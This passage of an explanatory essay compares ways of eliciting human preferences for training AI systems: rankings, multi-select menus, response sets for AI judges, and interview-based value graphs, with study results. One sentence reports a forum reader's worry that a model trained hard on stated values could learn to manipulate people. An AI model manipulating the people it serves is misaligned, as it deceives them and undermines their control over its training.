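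Developers have often collected rankings and then discarded part of the information. InstructGPT's developers split the rankings into pairs to train that predecessor of ChatGPT, and many academic projects keep only the best and worst replies. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) introduces *Ranked Choice Preference Optimization*, which trains a language model directly on picks or partial rankings. Tang and Feng tried it with Plackett–Luce and a version of the *Mallows* model, which uses only the order of the replies. For a pair, the Mallows model gives the better reply the same chance of winning however much better it is.

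The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small language model. In the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard tests, another language model acts as a judge and compares Llama's answers with reference answers. The length-adjusted column corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 wins | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, direct preference optimisation | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
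| Best pick, Plackett–Luce | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Top two, Plackett–Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Pairs, Mallows | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Best pick, Mallows | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Top two, Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The best method had a win rate 12.8 percentage points higher than direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2, but the Mallows model trained only on pairs achieved two-thirds of this gain. The choice of preference model therefore seems to matter more than the extra options. Most of the gain also disappears after adjusting for response length. With a second language model, Gemma 2 9B, top-two training raised the ordinary win rate by 3.7 points but lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 2.4 points.

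We can learn little about human preferences from these results, because a reward model produced all the rankings, and a reward model can compare any two options. Tang and Feng stopped at the top two because they expected longer rankings to contain more noise. With human annotators, some of that noise could come from options they can't compare.

### Why a ranking still forces an answer

The person in the candour example prefers A+ to A but has no other preference among A, A+ and B. A full ranking makes them express two more preferences by placing B above A+, below A or in between. If they draw a weight at random, they will put B first 37.5% of the time, second 12.5% of the time and last 50% of the time. A single ranking looks like that of someone with settled views, but ranking the same replies on several occasions might reveal the missing preferences, because B would change position while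 A+ always stayed above A.

A ranking of three options may even look more trustworthy than pairwise answers. Forced pairwise choices sometimes form cycles, as they did in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, and the developer can then see that something is wrong. A ranking can't be circular, so if the developer splits it into pairs, the three recorded preferences will always be consistent, because the person gave them all at once.

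Comparing groups of options has a similar drawback. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges videos of a simulated robot by similarity. The user selects two groups and says which is closer to the behaviour they want. The system then turns the answer back into pairs, so a comparison between groups of eight and five, for example, becomes eight pairwise preferences.

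In a simulation with six tasks, robots trained this way had final scores 69% higher on average, after rescaling, than robots trained on ordinary pairs. The simulated judge used the true scores to choose groups that covered the whole range from bad to good behaviour. The method also recorded more preferences, an average of 690 against 400, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test with experts, the new interface yielded 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs did, counting the pairs the system generated rather than the judgements the experts made.

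Group comparisons suit videos of robots, which people can take in at a glance and which usually have a clear goal. The simulated judge had a single true score for every video and skipped groups whose scores overlapped too much. With written replies, someone might say that a group of blunt replies is better on the whole, and the system would record several firm preferences between individual replies, including pairs the person can't compare.

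### Selecting every reply that nothing else beats

People who can select more than one reply don't have to break ties or fill gaps in their preferences. If someone selects both A and B from a menu of two, they could be indifferent or have a gap in their preferences. Adding A+, an improved version of A, can show which. Someone who is indifferent between A and B will select only A+, because they prefer it to both. Someone with a gap, such as a person who accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, will select A+ and B.

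A person who misses small differences can also select A+ and B, so the developer should improve B too, as in the two-sided test. The last row of the table describes the person from that test whose weight on candour is 0.48.

| Person | Selects from A, A+ and B | Selects from B, B+ and A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | A+ | B+ |
| Accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 | A+ and B | B+ and A |
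| Misses small differences | A+ and B | B+ |

Two menus can therefore replace the four pairwise questions in that test, but like those questions, they can give misleading results if dissimilar replies are harder to compare.

Selecting several replies also shows that M can be a reasonable compromise. The person with the gap prefers neither A nor B to M, so they will select all three, even though they would not pick M as the best if they settled on any weight other than 0.5.

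If the developer asks for every "acceptable" reply, someone might include A because it is good enough, even though they prefer A+. It is safer to ask people to leave out a reply only if another one on the menu is better.

### Gift cards and paid tasks

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports an experiment that looked for both ties and gaps in the same person's preferences. The 273 participants saw 50 different menus drawn from six options, each consisting of two £10 gift cards, and could select as many options as they liked from each menu. One group had to select at least one option, while the other could pay a small cost to avoid or delay the choice.

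Gerasimou compared each person's answers with three rules:

- With complete preferences, people select every option that is at least as good as all the others.
- Under *undominated choice*, people with gaps select every option that nothing else on the menu beats.
- Under *dominant choice*, people with gaps select an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise postpone.

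If offered A, A+ and B, someone with a gap between A+ and B would select both A+ and B under undominated choice, but would postpone under dominant choice. Under dominant choice, selecting several options is a sign of indifference and postponing is a sign of a gap.

For each person, a computer then found the rule and set of preferences whose predictions came closest to their answers. It measured closeness by dividing the number of options in both the person's selection and the predicted one by the number in at least one of them. If a rule predicts A+ and B but the person selects only A+, the score is one-half. This measure treats leaving out one option as a smaller error than selecting the wrong one.

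For about 55% of participants, one of the three rules explained their choices well. Complete preferences best explained 33% of all participants, and one of the two rules with gaps best explained 22%. In a 2024 version of the analysis, nearly two-thirds of the people best explained by a rule with gaps had both ties and gaps, or about one in seven participants overall. Gerasimou also found that people who could avoid choosing were more consistent when they did choose, which supports the earlier headset experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues.

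The estimated share of participants with gaps in their preferences could be too high, because gaps allow many more patterns. Six options have 4,683 possible complete rankings, including those with ties, but 204,844 possible transitive preferences with at least one gap. Someone with complete preferences who makes a few mistakes may happen to fit a pattern with gaps better. The estimate could also be too low, because 45% of participants fitted none of the rules well, and some of them may have had gaps too.

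In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) asked 214 people to choose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and memory. People could select several tasks from a menu, and a random draw picked one of them. They saw all 11 possible menus at least twice, once with no bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent for selecting more tasks.

Someone who can select multiple options has no reason to select both of two equally good ones, so people may leave out some of their best options. The bonus gives them a reason to include these, but they may also add options that are slightly worse. The true set of best options should lie between the selections made without and with the bonus, and if the two selections match, the researcher knows the set exactly.

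Bouacida could identify the best options exactly in every menu for only 18% of people, and could set upper and lower limits for another 40%. Most of the others failed the test in only one or two menus, possibly by mistake. People selected more than one task in 54% of choices. They did so less often after watching a video about the tasks or trying them out, so some multiple selections came from a lack of information. But many people still selected several tasks after practising.

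Of the people whose best options Bouacida could identify exactly, 97% gave answers that fitted complete preferences. This doesn't mean incomplete preferences are rare, because the group includes only people whose answers matched in every menu, with and without the bonus. Bouacida also gave participants no way to avoid choosing.

### Selecting every reasonable rating

People can also select several answers when they rate one reply. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies questions such as "is this comment toxic?", where both "yes" and "no" may be reasonable. It compares forced choice with *response sets*, where a rater selects every reasonable answer.

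Forced ratings can hide the difference between disagreement and doubt. Suppose half of raters think only "yes" is reasonable for one comment and the other half think only "no" is. For a second comment, every rater thinks both answers are reasonable and tosses a coin to choose one. Forced ratings split evenly for both comments. With response sets, where raters select every answer they find reasonable, 50% accept "yes" for the first comment and 100% accept it for the second.

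Guerdan and colleagues model a forced rating in three steps. A rater has a set of answers they would endorse after careful thought, may make errors in reporting that set, and then picks one answer from it. The last step can distort the results when a developer uses human ratings to test an AI judge. A person and an AI judge could both consider "yes" and "no" reasonable, but appear to disagree because the person says "no" when in doubt and the AI says "yes".

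Researchers tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The judge ranked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" solves the problem if raters always use it when both answers are reasonable. Questions with more answers need more than one extra option, because even three answers can form seven different sets of reasonable answers.

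These sets describe which ratings a person accepts, not which replies they prefer. Someone could accept both "helpful" and "not helpful" as descriptions of A and still be sure that A+ is better. But the same lesson applies to comparisons of replies. If a developer only has people's forced choices, a reward model that breaks ties differently than they did will look wrong even when it has learned their preferences correctly.

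### How much reading is an answer worth?

The table compares the most information an answer could contain with the number of replies someone has to read to give it. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A real answer usually contains less than the maximum because some answers are more likely than others.

| Question | Possible answers | Maximum information | Per reply read |
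|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two | 2 | 1.00 bit | 0.50 |
| Pick the best of three | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.53 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 2.00 bits | 0.50 |
| Rank three | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.86 |
| Rank four | 24 | 4.58 bits | 1.15 |
| Select one or more of three | 7 | 2.81 bits | 0.94 |
| Select one or more of four | 15 | 3.91 bits | 0.98 |

By this measure, picking the best of three is hardly more efficient than picking the better of two, but it has the advantage of providing a different kind of information. Ranking looks the most efficient, partly because it makes the person put replies they can't compare in an arbitrary order. Selecting from three replies is almost as efficient per reply and doesn't force an order.

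The table leaves out the effort of comparing replies. Someone who ranks four long replies has to keep them all in mind, and may compare the last two carelessly. A developer could limit the extra reading by adding a third reply only when someone has chosen inconsistently between the same two.

### When an extra option changes the choice

An added option can change people's choice rates without changing what anyone wants. Suppose someone picks each of two replies, A and B, half the time, and the developer adds a reworded copy of A. The person should still pick B half the time and divide the other half between the two versions of A. The logit model predicts one-third for each reply because it assumes that the ratio between two choice rates doesn't depend on the other options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. Their correlated model can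 avoid the problem by treating the two versions of A as nearly identical.

Other context effects are harder to fix. In the *decoy effect*, adding an option that is clearly worse than x, but not clearly worse than y, makes people more likely to choose x. In the small-improvement test's menu of A, A+ and B, A is clearly worse than A+ but not worse than B, so it could make A+ seem more attractive. Someone with a gap might then select only A+ and look indifferent between A and B.

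No random utility model allows this. If someone picks A+ over B 62.5% of the time, adding A can only leave that rate unchanged or lower it, because an extra option never makes A+ the best when it wasn't before. Suppose the rate rises to 75%. The formula that combines pairs with best-of-three choices then gives

P(A ≻ A+ ≻ B) = 62.5% − 75% = −12.5%

which is impossible. The formula works only if people value the replies in the same way in both menus. Collecting complete rankings of three avoids negative probabilities, but the decoy could still affect the rankings.

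Bouacida's data also suggest that the menu affects which tasks people select. The model that fitted 96% of people's selections gives each person one complete ranking of the tasks but lets their selections depend on the menu. For example, someone might select two tasks from one menu because they seem close enough in value, and only the better one from another. The first menu alone could make their preferences look incomplete, even though the model gives them a complete ranking.

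A developer can check for a decoy effect by offering A+ and B both with and without A, well apart in time, and comparing how often people choose A+. Offering the menu of B, B+ and A as often as the menu of A, A+ and B keeps the decoy from always favouring the blunt reply. But B may make B+ more appealing, so decoy effects in both menus could still hide the gap.

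## Is it better to ask people for their reasons than for their choices?

When people choose, trade or rank options, a developer learns what they did but not why. Suppose the person in the candour example picks the gentle reply, B, over the blunt one, A. The choice alone suggests that they like gentle replies. If they add that the writer is fifteen and has never shown anyone a story before, the developer also learns that they might prefer the blunt reply for a professional writer.

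But people can misjudge their own reasons or struggle to put them into words. Guided interviews have had encouraging results so far, while plain choices have mostly worked better than written instructions or explanations in studies that compared them.

### What a choice leaves out

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers shouldn't treat preferences as basic, because people construct them from values and other reasons. A preference only ranks two options. It might reflect a disposition to choose one, a liking for it or a judgement that it is better overall, and it doesn't include the person's reasons. Without those reasons, they argue, a learner is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

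They propose a model of decisions with three stages, which the table applies to replies A and B.

| Stage | What the person does | In the candour example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | judges each option by each value separately | A scores (8, 3) and B scores (3, 8) |
| Commensurate | weighs the values against each other, as far as they can | any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable, so neither reply is better |
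| Decide | acts on the ranking, which may have gaps | picks B, on the rule "when in doubt, be gentle" |

A developer who records only the choice sees only the result of the last stage. Someone who gives candour a weight of exactly 0.4 would also pick B, but because they prefer it. Tan and colleagues describe a person who must either stay in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. If this person leaves, a standard reward model would infer that they value security more. But they may have been unable to rank the two lives and left because a friend was leaving too.

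Tan and colleagues also object that combining values into one score assumes people can always trade one value against another. But Drago and colleagues' model avoids that assumption without asking anyone for reasons, so the objection is more an argument against single scores than for interviews.

The case for asking people for their reasons depends more on another of their claims, that choices alone may reveal too little about the concepts people apply. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for example, someone has to compare it with what the field already knows. A learner that sees only which papers the person picked might not discover that they were making this comparison.

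### Reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps someone work out what a value means to them and then uses the conversation to judge new cases. In their first study, 21 people watched simulated agents gather apples on a small grid and judged whether one of them, the blue agent, behaved respectfully. Each agent owned one of four orchards. The system works like this:

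1. It groups the recorded behaviours by similarity and shows the person a typical example from each group.
2. The person says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they could consider.
4. The person responds, and can revise their judgements if they have changed their mind.
5. The system finds the behaviour it is least sure about and asks the person to judge and explain that one too.
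6. The language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to classify new behaviour as respectful or not.

Suppose someone objects that the blue agent took apples from another agent's orchard. The language model might guess that the person cares about boundaries, and ask whether it matters if the blue agent cleared away some garbage first. The person may then realise that this does matter to them.

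A second study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. After the dialogue, participants in both studies labelled 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues tested how well different models predicted 20 of these labels. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model | What it learned from | Respectful agents | Self-driving car |
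|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with dialogue | a few examples, explanations and the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without dialogue | a few examples and explanations | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network | 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |

(The first study used balanced accuracy, which gives the two possible labels equal weight even if one is more common.)

The dialogue improved predictions in both studies, although the second was very small and its result was borderline (p = 0.05). But both language models read people's explanations, so the comparison shows that adding reflection helps, but not whether explanations improve on predictions made from choices alone.

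The neural network provides a rough test of that. It did worse than the dialogue in the first study and much better in the second. It used more examples, but they took less time to collect. At the average speed, people would have needed about seven minutes to label 30 car dilemmas, while the dialogue took them over 18 minutes. However, Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a current language model might learn more from the same conversations.

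The dialogue may also have changed the values it was meant to uncover. In the first study, seven of the 21 people revised their judgements, and some said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. People labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so if the dialogue had changed someone's view, a model given that dialogue would predict their labels better even if the dialogue revealed nothing about what they thought beforehand.

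### Interviews that produce a graph of values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value more narrowly, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as a criterion people use in choosing that isn't merely a means to something else. If you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you need one that is open, but only the wish for somewhere intimate reflects a value.

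Researchers asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to one of three contentious requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked each person what they pay attention to when making such choices. If someone answered with a slogan or rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, and the person could ask for changes.

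In one interview, the participant began by writing that abortion was murder. When asked about a difficult decision guided by their faith, they recalled a time at college when they thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion. They had since changed their mind, and now tried to consider other people's feelings and look to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to do so would violate their own faith. They finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting it.

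The interview revealed a history that no choice between two replies would have revealed. But the card printed with the transcript omits the condition the participant insisted on, so a model that followed the card would do something the participant had explicitly rejected.

The next step links the cards into a graph. GPT-4 writes stories about people who switch from living by one value to living by another, and each participant reads three of them and says whether the person in each story became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about the old value or by balancing it with other concerns. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the graph gets a link from the old value to the new one.

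This structure can leave values unranked. For a question about a boy who wouldn't do his homework, participants thought it was wiser to ignite curiosity than to instil discipline, but they ranked neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues think most apparent conflicts disappear once people look behind slogans, specify the context or find a value that balances the conflicting ones. They leave the remaining conflicts, about 4%, out of the graph.

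Leaving out the pairs of values that people couldn't rank makes them hard to tell apart from pairs that nobody considered. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, but 85 values form 3,570 pairs. The 500 participants saw three stories each and could make only 1,500 judgements, so most pairs have no link because nobody considered them. A learner would need a separate label for pairs that people considered and couldn't rank. The links also record majority opinion about fictional people, so a graph of one person's values would need many more judgements from that person.

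About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. But people may readily accept a well-written card. When Klingefjord and colleagues merged similar cards, 95% of people said the merged version represented them well, even though it could be a card the chatbot had written for someone else. The matching may have been very good, but a better test would also include cards that didn't match. This matters because people can sincerely give reasons that aren't theirs, as they did in Wu's experiment when they defended replies they had rejected.

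This study didn't include training a model on the graph, so it doesn't show whether the cards lead to better behaviour. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post announcing the work, warned that a model trained hard to score well on the stated values could still learn to manipulate people. The reader thought the approach works because a language model with ordinary human common sense interprets the cards and pursues them only mildly.

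In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) criticize values written as plain text as well as preferences. For example, if a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. They want more structured representations, such as the cards, that specify what counts as a value and when one value improves on another. They present no new interview results and describe such approaches as mostly theoretical.

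Edelman and colleagues also note that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they simply accepted. This problem affects both interview methods.

### Evidence in favour of choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly compared choices with written instructions. They asked 267 people to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. People could look back at their choices while writing, and they had a reason to write good prompts because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang tested how many of the new choices Claude Opus 4.5 could predict when given different information.

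| What the AI agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

People's choices did slightly better than their prompts, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Two choices were enough to match a prompt, as long as they weren't easy choices. Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices, so text can convey this kind of preference. But people left useful information out of their prompts, which averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

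The results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with no difference for the rest. The advantage of choices was greater for people whose decisions more often broke the rules of expected utility theory, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe. People were also poor at judging which method suited them. When they had to choose one agent to act for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference chose the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than chance.

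Ellis and Huang tested a single message written without help, whereas an interviewer could have asked about whatever the prompt left out. People may also have been unable to rank many of the lotteries. Four of the five hard questions in the first part came from Agranov and Ortoleva's work on people who choose to randomise, and the second part used similar questions.

The other main piece of evidence is *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), in which people compared the results of whole allocation systems. In earlier studies of organ allocation, people chose which of two patients should get an organ. For example, one system might give each recipient more years of life and let more people survive the wait, but provide fewer transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. Because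 each option describes the overall pattern, people can express priorities that don't show up when they judge one case at a time.

Each system had scores on six measures, and the learner modeled a system's value to the person as a weighted sum of these scores. Every answer ruled out some weights, and the learner picked the next question to narrow down the rest. The 26 people who finished needed 40 comparisons on average, while 22 others gave up early. Each person's learned weights predicted 76% of their answers to ten new comparisons, or 80% without the ones they had called "too close to call".

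People could also explain their answers, and 13 did so at least once. For these 13, Zilberstein and colleagues compared the weighted sum with language models that read both the answers and the explanations. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of the new answers. The best language model predicted 73.1% on its own and 79.2% when it also received the learned weights.

This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. Thirteen people answered 130 test questions between them, so the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is four questions. Zilberstein and colleagues also didn't test a language model that had people's choices but not their explanations. The explanations could therefore have helped the language models, even though the models might have been worse than the weighted sum at using the choices.

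The learner also treats "too close to call" as a near-tie, even if the person has a gap in their preferences. If the person in the candour example gave this answer for A and B, the learner would infer that their weight on candour was between about 0.49 and 0.51, rather than anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Do the results conflict?

Both studies judge a method by how well it predicts later choices. This makes sense for people with complete preferences, but a learner that understands a conflicted person better can score worse. Suppose the person in the candour example draws a new weight between 0.3 and 0.7 for each question. One learner wrongly assumes that the weight is always 0.55. Another uses the correct range, and predicts either choice with equal probability whenever the range doesn't settle the question.

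| Question | Believes the weight is 0.55 | Knows the range |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| A+ or B? | 62.5% correct | 50% correct |
| A+ or A? | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Average | 71% | 67% |

The second learner could match the first learner's accuracy by predicting whichever reply wins at more of the acceptable weights. It can't be more accurate, because no one can predict a weight that the person hasn't drawn yet. Scoring learners on their predictions therefore doesn't reward knowing that A+ and B are incomparable, which a learner needs to know to decide whether to ask the person.

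This doesn't explain why written prompts did worse in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Neither agent could record a conflict, and people seem to have relatively few gaps in their preferences about simple gambles. The prompts did worse mainly because they contained less useful information.

The mixed results may have more to do with who supplied the list of relevant considerations. People choosing lotteries saw the prizes, the odds and summary statistics, and people in the transplant study saw six measures. Participants only had to reveal how much each one mattered, and choices reveal that well. Blair and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Labels did better in the car study, where the neural network received a ready-made list of each dilemma's features. Dialogue did better in the orchard study, where the network received only the layout of the grid and people used 12 different features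 to judge respect. The two studies were small and differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading.

If this is right, reasons are most useful for finding out what matters to someone, and choices are most useful for finding out how much it matters. Flanigan and Si's proposal uses both in this way, by asking people for their priorities before interpreting their comparisons.

### What a fair comparison would measure

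A fair test would give every method the same amount of participants' time, the same options and the same language model. One group would only choose, a second would choose and explain their choices, and a third would be interviewed. Some people in each group should be able to say that they can't decide, so that the researchers don't confuse the benefit of giving reasons with the benefit of reporting indecision. The researchers should also run the language model on the second group's choices without the explanations, a comparison missing from the transplant study.

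Tests of a learner should still include predicting people's answers, but mainly on questions that people answer the same way each time. Some of these questions should involve considerations that never came up during training. For example, if someone has only judged replies about short stories, a learner that has been given their reasons should have an advantage when the next request is for feedback on a eulogy.

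The researchers could separately test whether each learner identifies the pairs a person can't rank. They could use the two-sided test and check whether the learner predicts all four of the person's answers. A learner that labels every close decision a conflict would fail, because it would also miss the easy comparisons between two versions of the same reply.

To find out whether an interview changes people's values, the researchers could ask some of the test questions before it and again several weeks later. They could also randomly assign people to interviewers that suggest different considerations. If people's later choices depended on which interviewer they had, the method would be shaping their values as well as recording them. People may be glad to have thought the question through, so a change isn't necessarily bad. To check, the researchers could show them unlabeled decisions based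 on their earlier and later views and ask which they want the AI system to make.
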